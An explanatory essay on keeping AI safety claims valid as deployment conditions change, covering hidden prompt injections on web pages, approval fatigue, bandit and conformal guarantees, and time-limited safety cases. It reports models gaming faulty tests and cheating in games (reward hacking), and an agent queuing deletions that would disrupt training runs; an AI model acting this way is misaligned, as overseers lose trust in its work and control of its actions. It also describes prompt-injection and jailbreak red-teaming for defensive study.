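Before AI agents read web pages, nobody had much reason to hide instructions for them there. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 such instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Some were meant to disrupt an AI system or improve somebody's reputation, while others only told it not to copy the content. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, up to 8% of the time.

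Google also searched large snapshots of the public web and found that the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, though three months is too short a period for a reliable forecast. Most of the attempts were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google gives two reasons to expect the number to keep rising. AI systems become more valuable targets as they become more capable, and attackers can use AI agents to reduce the cost of an attack. The reward for attacking an email assistant successfully also grows as the assistant becomes more popular.

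### Users stop checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve its actions one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

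The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most approvals with an automated check. But the difference is large. The check blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse during long sessions. It missed only six commands that a tester caught.

There is also some evidence that trust grows over months, which is different from fatigue within a session. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval about 20% of the time, and highly experienced users more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. Some of them had perhaps switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which may be a sensible way to supervise an agent.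 The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn what Claude can do.

A decline in oversight matters more when the oversight was good to begin with. Suppose the email assistant's safety case relies on an employee to check every outgoing message. If the employee catches 90% of the bad ones at first and 70% a year later, three times as many get through, even though the assistant hasn't changed. With the testers' detection rates, the increase would be only about 14%, because most of the bad messages were already getting through.

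### Successful systems get riskier work

If a system goes a year without a serious failure, its owner has good reason to trust it with more important work. But that record comes from the old work, so it is weaker evidence about the new work it helped to justify.

Agents are taking on work with more direct consequences. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

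Downloads don't show whether an agent used a tool. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work. In high-stakes occupations, these tools usually handle the safer tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Payments are the main exception so far.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar shift across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, though Anthropic calls these price estimates coarse. More demanding work also fails slightly more often. In other Anthropic research, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college degree, compared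 with 70% of those that require less than a high school education.

A falling failure rate can hide this kind of change. If a company halves its assistant's failure rate but then gives it work in which each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half. The debate-based safety case from the UK AI Security Institute has the same weakness because its formula assumes a constant limit on the damage from one decision.

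### Outputs come back as inputs

About one in four web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Developers train new models on such pages, and agents read them while working.

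Repeatedly training models on their own output can make later models more uniform, an effect known as model collapse. *Dream machine* (2026) describes experiments in which the effect was noticeable by the fifth or sixth generation, but it calls the evidence mixed on whether released models have deteriorated in this way. Developers can also choose what to train on, so AI text can become more common on the web without becoming equally common in their training data.

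A faster loop operates within a single task, when an agent reads the results of its actions and tries again. Each retry gives it another chance for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. *COBALT* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect feedback on their code. The models couldn't alter the faulty tests, so the right response was to defend a correct program, but even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the tests.

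*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed five models in text-based games designed to reveal reward hacking. Models that retained their memory from one game to the next tended to keep cheating once they had started. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it. An evaluator who clears a model's memory before every test would miss this pattern, and a company that then deployed the model with memory switched on would be running it under untested conditions. Cheating was also generally more common on harder tasks, so giving an agent more difficult work may strengthen the pattern.

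None of these measurements gives a value for ε or r. Malicious web pages, for example, may have multiplied partly because attackers got better tools, which would have happened without any particular AI product. But the measurements show that conditions can become harder in several ways at once after launch, and that a developer can't assume these changes will cancel out.

### Commercial aviation

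Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that feedback from deployment can make a system safer. Fortune (2025) reports on a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, and MIT News gives the figures for the three decades from 1978.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
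| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39 over half a century, roughly halving each decade, and the improvement didn't slow down as flying became safer. A decline that long is hard to dismiss as luck. But if the number of boardings also doubled in a decade, the number of deaths would stay the same.

Much of the improvement in aviation safety came from better aircraft and better-trained crews, but air traffic control, airports and weather forecasts improved as well. These are part of a single aircraft's deployment environment, so although the weather didn't get any milder, that environment did become safer, because people kept working on it.

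People made aircraft safer by responding to failures. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, manufacturers change the design, and regulators can order every airline to install the fix. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls. Death rates don't show how much of the improvement in safety came from reporting and how much from new technology.

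Reports of close calls can be valuable because they give engineers a chance to fix a fault before it causes a crash. Suppose a fault causes 100 close calls for every crash, and each close call has a 5% chance of leading to a fix. The odds are then five to one that engineers fix the fault before the first crash. If people rarely report close calls, so the chance is only 0.5%, the odds are two to one that the crash comes first.

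Learning from incident reports works in aviation because most failures are local and crews usually recover from them. Aircraft designs also change slowly, so last year's report still applies to the aircraft flying today. When Boeing altered the flight controls of an established design for the 737 MAX, the design's long safety record offered little protection, and two crashes killed 346 people.

The dangers in ordinary flying, such as thunderstorms, also don't adapt to the defences or target the least experienced crews. When attackers did adapt, aviation's methods worked less well. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 exploited crews' training to cooperate with hijackers. Airlines then reinforced cockpit doors, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out before crashing the plane.

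### How far the precedent applies to AI

AI deployment meets some of these conditions. Many of an agent's mistakes are local and easy to undo, such as a bad edit to a file with a backup. But Stein notes that agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and that a fault in a widely used model affects every agent built on it. In the San Francisco outage, hundreds of Waymo cars needed help at once, whereas a mechanical fault usually strands one aircraft. One advantage of software over aircraft is that a developer can update every copy it controls within hours.

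Developers can also report close calls. Anthropic describes three internal ones, including one in which Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have disrupted training runs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Such accounts can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but outsiders can't tell how often these incidents happen from three examples the company selected itself.

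The cycle of failure and redesign can work quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check and shared the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Feedback measurably made this AI system safer, though the attacks were artificial and the exercise lasted only two weeks.

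AI designs change quickly. Anthropic published an outside comparison of its products with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the latest versions available on July 17, 2026. By the time the results came out three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the feature being compared, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the outcome. Incident reports go out of date in the same way. A weakness reported in an old model may also exist in its successor, but someone has to check the successor to find out.

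Many AI systems face attackers who adapt, as the tests of safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection showed. Aviation's record therefore supports the claim that AI agents will make fewer accidental mistakes better than it supports the claim that they will resist attacks. If the email assistant sometimes sends a file to the wrong colleague, its owner can collect reports, correct the cause and reasonably expect fewer such errors next year, provided the assistant's duties and underlying model stay much the same. The owner can't expect the same decline in successful attacks by strangers who write hostile emails, because they also learn from each failure.

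## Guarantees that allow for changing conditions

A developer who expects conditions to get harder after launch can still make mathematical guarantees. Some assume limits on how much or how fast the environment changes. Others allow any change but guarantee only good average performance, or hold for a fixed number of years.

### A budget for change

Suppose the email assistant can screen each incoming email with one of several filters. Afterwards it learns whether that filter judged the email correctly, but not how the other filters would have done. It has to find the best filter while attackers keep changing which one works. Learning theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines.

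Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let success rates change at any time and in any pattern, as long as the total change stays within a budget V. The total is the sum of the largest changes in any option's success rate from each round to the next. A budget of 1 covers one filter whose success rate falls from 100% to 0% from one round to the next, or ten separate drops of 10 percentage points.

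The learner's regret is the number of successes it loses, on average, compared with somebody who always knew the best option of the moment. Over T rounds with a fixed number of options, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is of the order

V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

In the proof, an opponent divides the rounds into batches of length Δ and secretly makes one filter better than the rest by ε in each batch. Distinguishing an advantage of ε from luck takes about 1/ε² trials, so if the opponent sets ε to about 1/√Δ, the batch ends before the learner can reliably identify the better filter. The learner then loses about εΔ = √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total. The switches use up about εT/Δ = T/Δ^(3/2) of the budget. Setting this amount equal to V gives Δ = (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting that into T/√Δ gives the formula.

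For a million emails, ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows.

| Budget V | Emails per batch | Number of batches | Loss per batch | Total regret | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10% |

In a stationary environment, the regret would be about √T, or 1,000, so even a budget of 1 makes the guarantee ten times weaker. One reason is that it is no longer clear how much past data the learner should use. Old results make its estimates more precise, but they may describe filters that attackers have since learned to beat.

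If change continues at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. For example, if success rates keep shifting by 0.001 per email, V is 0.001T, and the regret stays at a tenth of all emails however long the assistant runs. The average loss shrinks toward zero only if the pace of change does too. Anyone who cites this theorem to argue that the assistant will end up nearly as good as the best filter is therefore assuming that change will slow down after deployment.

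The company also has to choose V. For a related problem, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that achieves nearly the best possible regret without knowing the budget in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studied noise-free problems in which one option may improve while nobody is using it. In these problems, however, a learner that tries to do well for every budget at once can do worse than learners that know the budget, by a factor of at least order (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of options. For a million rounds and 100 options, that is a factor of ten, again ignoring constants.

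Zhang also points out that less noise doesn't remove the need to keep checking rejected options. For the email assistant, this means occasionally using a previously failed filter on a real email. The formula counts the resulting mistakes as if they all did equal and limited harm.

### An average that holds whatever happens

Another kind of guarantee doesn't limit how much conditions can change. It comes from conformal prediction, which turns any model's forecast into a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. Suppose the company employs people to review suspicious emails, and a model forecasts each hour how many will arrive in the next hour. The company wants a range that contains the actual number 90% of the time. The standard method makes the range around each forecast wide enough that it would have contained the actual number for 90% of past forecasts.

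This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. The guarantee weakens if conditions drift. For one version of the method, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that the range contains the true value with a probability of at least

1 − 2α − 2D,

where α is the error rate the user chose. D is the average distance between past conditions and present ones, and the distance between two sets of conditions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With α = 5%, the guarantee is 90% if nothing has changed and 80% if D is 0.05. At a D of 0.45 it is zero.

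Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a guarantee that doesn't depend on D. Their method keeps a working error level, αₜ, and adjusts it after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. If the target is 10% and the step size is 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises the level by 0.001, which narrows the next range. These changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

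The level can't wander far. If it falls below zero, the range includes every possible number, so the next forecast can't miss and the level rises. If it goes above one, the range is empty, so the next forecast has to miss and the level falls. Since the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the sum of all its adjustments is limited, and that sum is γ times the total difference between target and actual errors. Dividing by γT gives

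|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 10% and 10,000 hourly forecasts (about 14 months), the right-hand side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091. The average error rate is therefore between about 9.1% and 10.9%, even if an attacker chooses every number.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by forecasting how much stock prices would fluctuate. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they show four on which a version with a fixed level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's hit rate, averaged over two-year windows, differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

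### Errors at the worst moment

The guarantee on the two-year average can hold even if the method fails for most of a week. Suppose suspicious emails arrive so regularly that the company's forecast is right for 900 hours in a row, a little over five weeks. The error level climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the range shrinks to nothing. If an attack then begins, the method can miss for 112 hours in a row before the level falls below zero, leaving the company with too few reviewers for almost five days. An attacker who can influence the traffic could cause this deliberately by keeping it regular beforehand.

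A larger step size shortens such a streak. With γ = 0.1, the method can miss at most 12 times in a row. But its ranges then swing between very wide and very narrow, and with an extremely large step it alternates between "any number" and "no number". Liang, Ren and Chen show in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) that a method that gives only these two useless answers can achieve an average of exactly 90%. Principato and Stoltz note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) that adaptive methods generally don't guarantee how wide their ranges will be.

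A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès (2022), *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, addresses part of this. It runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. This limits the error over every stretch of a chosen length, but the limit depends on how fast conditions change during that stretch.

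If the company wants the error rate to be right in each hour, it again needs a change budget. Liang and colleagues add up the differences between the actual and intended chance of a miss at each moment. They prove that the lowest total anyone can guarantee is of the order √T + V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V now measures how much the distribution of forecast errors changes. Their method gets close to that total by discarding old data whenever the miss rate in a recent stretch is too far from the target to be a coincidence. The result also requires the data points to be independent, which they aren't if attackers respond to what happened before.

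Late feedback adds to the difficulty. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), accuracy at a given moment then also depends on how much conditions shift during the delay. For example, a company that discovers a leak only after several months would be correcting for conditions that have since changed.

Protection against change can also make forecasts worse when nothing is changing. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied methods that must keep the average error over T forecasts within a margin of order T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence. When β is at most ½, a method can do this and still match, up to constants, the standard method's accuracy at each moment under stable conditions. When β is above ½, it must be less accurate. For 10,000 forecasts, ignoring constants, a margin of 1 percentage point allows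 an average momentary error of 1 point, but tightening the margin to 0.1 points raises that error to 10 points.

Even a perfect forecaster has runs of good and bad luck. With a true error rate of 10%, the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts typically differs from 1,000 by about 30. A margin of 0.1 percentage points allows a difference of only 10, so the method has to compensate for luck by deliberately making ranges too wide or too narrow. A company that demands a very exact long-run average therefore gets worse forecasts for individual hours.

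### Planning for a range that widens

A developer can also list the environments that might arise and choose the plan whose worst outcome across them is best. If the list stays the same over time, this is the case of the bounded environment in which hostile emails never exceed 200 a year. But present conditions are a better guide to next week than to next year, so it makes sense to include more environments for later dates.

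Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this by limiting the speed of change. Suppose an agent knows exactly how its environment works at time t₀, and the environment changes by at most L per step. At a later time t, the true environment must be within a distance of

L · |t − t₀|

of the one the agent knows. The agent considers everything within that distance and picks the action with the best worst case. After acting, it measures the environment again, so the range starts from zero.

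The widening range limits how much a plan can lose. Let V₀ be the total reward the plan would earn if the environment stayed as it was at t₀, and Vₜ the total if it stayed as it is at t. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, by a discount factor δ per step. If L is the most that any action's expected reward can change in one step, then

|V₀ − Vₜ| ≤ L · |t − t₀| / (1 − δ).

Suppose each reward is between −1 and 1, δ is 0.9, and L is 0.002. A plan's total is then between −10 and 10. A plan worth 5 today is guaranteed to be worth at least 3 after 100 steps, 0 after 250 steps, and −10 after 750 steps. Since −10 is the lowest value possible, the guarantee is uninformative from that point on.

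Planning for the worst case can give worse results when the worst case doesn't happen. In one experiment, Lecarpentier and Rachelson put an agent between two bridges, each crossing holes and leading to a goal. The goal on the right was closer, but either bridge could become slippery as time passed. An agent that planned as if conditions would stay the same always set off to the right. An agent that planned for the worst case always went left, where the worst case was better. It did better than the other agent when the right bridge became slippery and worse when the left one did. Its results varied less overall, and it had the best average across the worst 5% of runs. Worst-case planning is also slow, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, which was six in this experiment.

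L is the most important assumption here. Past measurements can suggest a value, but a sudden jump breaks the guarantee. For example, a security team that estimated L from the AI models before Claude Mythos Preview would have planned for far too narrow a range.

Safety also depends on whether the system can keep up with changes in its environment. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that forecasts how much the environment will change over the next few steps and compares this with how much change the system has recovered from in tests. If the forecast is larger, the method restricts what the system may do. In experiments, this improved safety mainly in the short periods around a change, as intended. The method can't help with changes that the forecast misses.

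### Guarantees for a stated lifetime

Engineers who build dikes can't rebuild them every time the forecast changes. They traditionally design for a flood of a certain rarity, such as the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. This description fits only a stationary climate. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose that engineers state two things instead: the years during which the structure will be in use, and the chance that it fails at least once in those years. If pₜ is the chance of a flood too high for the dike in year t, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in N years is

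1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

The design life level is the water level for which this chance equals the risk that the engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and the dike has to last 50 years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of a flood in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If the risk grows by 5% a year, it reaches 10.9% in the final year, and the chance of a flood over the 50 years is about 88%. With the growing risk, a flood is almost as likely in the first 25 years as it is in 50 years with the constant risk. To keep the 50-year chance at 39.5% despite this growth, the engineers would have to start with a yearly risk of about 0.24%, which means building for a 420-year flood.

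Rootzén and Katz give an example in which both the average and the variability of the highest yearly water level grow by 0.2% a year. To keep the chance of flooding between 2015 and 2064 at 5%, the dike has to withstand a water level of 11.5 metres. Engineers who assumed the climate of 2015 would last would have built it for 10.9 metres. A dike for the following 50 years has to withstand 12.6 metres, so a requirement that a structure last 50 years needs to specify which 50 years.

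For the 11.5-metre dike, the average wait for the first flood is a less useful measure than the chance of a flood before 2065, because the average depends mostly on what happens after the dike has gone out of use. The average wait is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, while the chance of a flood before 2065 is 5% in both cases.

The method works equally well if conditions improve. In Manjimup, a town in Western Australia, the heaviest winter rains have become lighter, and Rootzén and Katz fitted a downward trend to data from 1930 to 2004. They estimated that the heaviest daily rainfall between 2011 and 2060 has a 5% chance of exceeding 121 millimetres. This calculation assumes that conditions will grow calmer, but Rootzén and Katz state that assumption, give the rate, and base it on 75 years of data. The standard error is still large, at 36 millimetres.

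A lifetime guarantee covers only the years until it ends, and it depends on a forecast of conditions in those years. Rootzén and Katz warn that a straight trend and a curved one may fit past data almost equally well and then diverge. They suggest testing how much the result depends on the choice of trend, accepting less risk where that choice matters a lot, and designing structures so that people can strengthen them later.

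### Cryptographic keys with expiry dates

Cryptographers also attach dates to their recommendations, though they don't usually calculate a probability. They measure the strength of a key in bits, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Every time attackers' computing power doubles, they can break keys that are one bit stronger. If it doubles every d years,

extra years of protection = d × extra bits.

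With a doubling time of 18 months, moving from 112 to 128 bits would buy 24 years.

The American standards agency NIST has long published dates after which a given level of cryptographic strength is no longer acceptable. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces an earlier version of NIST's table. In that version, 80-bit strength was acceptable through 2010, discouraged from 2011 through 2013, and disallowed from 2014. The table allowed 112-bit strength through 2030 and gave no end date for 128 bits or more. "Legacy use" was still allowed after these dates, so people could read old files or check old signatures.

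NIST has since revised its plans for digital signatures because quantum computers could break today's common signature schemes by a different method. A newer NIST table, reproduced by the energy industry standards body NAESB, allows 112-bit signatures until 2035, five years longer than before, but discourages them after 2030. It also disallows the common schemes after 2035 at every strength, including those that previously had no end date. This timeline was still a draft in mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting. In a draft revision of its key-management guide, NIST (2025) has removed the dates and refers readers to a separate document for them.

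The formula assumes that attackers get faster computers but no better methods. A mathematical discovery can remove decades of protection at once, as when Mythos Preview's attack cut the security of the smallest version of HAWK by 26 bits. Faster computers alone would have taken 39 years to do the same, at a doubling time of 18 months. An expiry date also can't protect a secret that must be kept past that date, because an attacker can copy an encrypted file today and keep it until decrypting it becomes practical.

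### Why some assumption has to remain

None of these methods gives a useful guarantee when the environment may change arbitrarily and a single mistake may do irreversible harm, and no better method could. Suppose two worlds have been identical until today, and tomorrow an agent must choose between two actions. In one world the first action is fatal and the second harmless, and in the other the reverse is true. The agent's records are the same in both worlds, so it has the same probability of choosing each action in both. It therefore has at least a 50% chance of dying in one of them. If it faces ten such choices, its chance of survival in the worst case is at most one in 1,024. More data or intelligence wouldn't help, because nothing that has happened so far distinguishes the two worlds.

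Adaptive conformal inference avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be right on any particular occasion. After a miss, it can widen its range, and the average recovers. An agent can't compensate for a fatal mistake by being careful afterwards. Learning theory usually aims for the average loss per round to approach zero, which allows the total loss to grow forever. Plaut and colleagues point out that when mistakes are irreparable, the total has to approach zero. With a change budget of 1, the guarantee for a million emails still permits about 10,000 mistakes. If one in a thousand of those mistakes were catastrophic, the company should expect ten catastrophes.

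An agent could refuse to act whenever it is unsure. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studied an agent that gets zero reward if it abstains. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial. It can stay safe by always abstaining, but then it is useless. This approach also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which wasn't true of the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's traffic.

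Asking a mentor doesn't remove the need for an assumption either. Plaut and colleagues proved a guarantee for agents that ask for help, but it assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. They show that without some such assumption, the task can be impossible even if the mentor follows a simple rule and the situations are fairly well behaved. They also assume a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

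Real environments are often less malicious than this, and an agent's past experience often helps predict what it will face next. But this is an assumption about the environment, and a developer who relies on it should state it. The assumption is least plausible where someone is looking for the agent's weak spots.

Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. The company that runs the email assistant can't verify a change budget for the next ten years, because the changes depend on what strangers do. But a program can check every night that the assistant still has no permission to send anything outside the company.

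## Setting time limits on a safety claim and withdrawing it

A nightly check helps only if somebody has decided beforehand what to do when it finds a problem. If the email assistant has regained its permission to send messages outside the company, someone has to notice and remove the permission before an attacker uses it. A company that can rely on this response only has to show that the risk will stay acceptable for as long as it takes to notice and fix a problem, rather than predict conditions for the next ten years.

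### A safety case that looks one month ahead

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. It claims instead that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a certain amount to the harm expected each year, measured for example in deaths.

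The developer first measures how much work the safeguards create for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice attacker would need answered. A red team, whose members are paid for getting past the safeguards, tries to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer instead tells members when they would have been banned and adds to their hours the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. Nobody on the red team may own shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a launch.

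An "uplift model" then converts these curves into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

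p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

With safeguards, a novice can still get just as far, but it takes longer and many people give up first. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and that without safeguards an attempt has a 10% chance of success once it has lasted 30 days. If 40% of novices persist that long, an average of 0.4 attempts succeed each year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of novices persist for the full 90, the average falls to 0.05. If 0.01 attempts a year would have succeeded without any assistant, the safeguards have reduced the assistant's contribution from 0.39 to 0.04 successful attempts a year.

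The model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. For the number of attempts, the cautious value is the highest that seems plausible over the period, because the number of attackers may grow after launch and they may share what they find.

After launch, far more people look for ways around the safeguards, and some publish what they find, so the red team keeps working for months. It may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the results suggest the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

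After launch, continuing tests show that the upper limit on the risk one month ahead is below the threshold, and the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. As long as both remain true, the developer has time to act before the risk reaches the threshold. The argument doesn't require attackers to lose interest or any particular safeguard to last. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, as a placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

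### If every safeguard fails at once

A forecast based on recent test results can't predict that somebody will publish a universal jailbreak tomorrow. The safety case therefore includes a separate claim that the risk would stay below the threshold for at least another month even if all the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

Clymer and colleagues support this claim with a simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a jailbreak appears that makes the assistant answer every request. The risk then rises gradually, because a novice with a jailbreak still has weeks or months of other work to do. With the example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who needs one month to respond has enough time.

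Those three months have to cover detection too. If the jailbreak circulates privately for two and a half months before the developer learns of it, a one-month correction comes two weeks late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, although a well-known one might. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause within days.

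### How much margin a developer needs

The same reasoning gives a general rule: the margin between the current risk and the threshold must exceed the growth in risk during detection and response. Suppose the risk is R, the threshold is T, and the risk doubles every d months. After m months the risk is R · 2^(m/d), which is below T as long as

m < d · log₂(T/R).

If the risk is one fifth of the threshold and doubles every two months, the time limit is 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.6 months. Detection and response together must take less than that.

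Detection time includes the wait for the next test. In the following table, the risk starts at 20% of the threshold and doubles every two months, test results are available immediately, and a correction takes one month.

| Time between tests | Detection and response | Risk when the correction takes effect | Highest safe starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 40% of threshold | 50% of threshold |
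| 3 months | 4 months | 80% | 25% |
| 6 months | 7 months | 226% | 8.8% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1,810% | 1.1% |

The last column also shows that a developer who tests monthly should start a correction once a test puts the risk at half the threshold. If the developer waits for the next test, the correction may come too late.

The margin also has to cover errors in the estimates. If the true risk could be twice the measured risk, the limit in the example falls from 4.6 months to 2.6. If the measured risk is right but doubles every month instead of every two months, the limit falls to 2.3 months. Doubling times can shrink, as they did for AI hacking ability.

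The rule fails if the risk jumps suddenly. If the risk is at one fifth of the threshold and rises tenfold overnight, it reaches twice the threshold before anybody can run a test. The developer can then only limit how much harm happens before the response takes effect. In the simulation, the work the novices still have to do limits that harm, and in other cases the developer can impose a limit.

Suppose a stranger finds an email that tricks the assistant into leaking confidential records every time, and the company needs four days to notice and respond. If a program outside the model limits the assistant to opening 50 confidential records a day, the stranger can obtain at most 200. Without that cap, a single email might be enough to leak them all. If an attacker could do unacceptable harm within the response time and the developer can't cap it, monitoring and quick correction aren't enough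 to justify the deployment.

### Writing the limits down

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state how long a safety case should hold and what would end it sooner. They should list the events that trigger a new review, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment, and explain how they would detect these events. The limits should be measurable and refer to a particular model version, deployment context and level of capability.

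The reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind's own claim covered, because "internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search and Android. DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. Without clear definitions, nobody can tell when a deployment has gone beyond the claim.

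The same happens with a claim like "The email assistant is safe against hostile email." A version with limits could look like this.

| Part of the claim | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The chance of a leak through hostile email is below 2% until the expiry date, and no leak exposes more than 200 records |
| System version | The model, instructions, filters and permissions in use on January 4, 2027 |
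| Users | The 40 employees of the sales department |
| Attacker resources | Outsiders without inside help who spend less than 40 hours developing an attack |
| Scale | At most 200 hostile emails a year; at most 50 confidential records opened a day |
| Expiry date | January 3, 2028 |
| Monitored quantities | Hostile emails per month; hours a red team needs to find a working attack; confidential records sent outside, checked daily |
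| Review triggers | More than 16 hostile emails in a month; a red-team success in under 40 hours; any leak; any change to the system or its users |
| Action on breach | The head of security turns off outside email within a day and turns it back on only after a new review |

The 2% comes from 200 emails, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The tests of AI safeguards showed that such an average can fail completely against attackers who adapt, so the company also has the red team keep searching for an attack that works reliably. If an outsider finds one first, the cap on records limits the damage.

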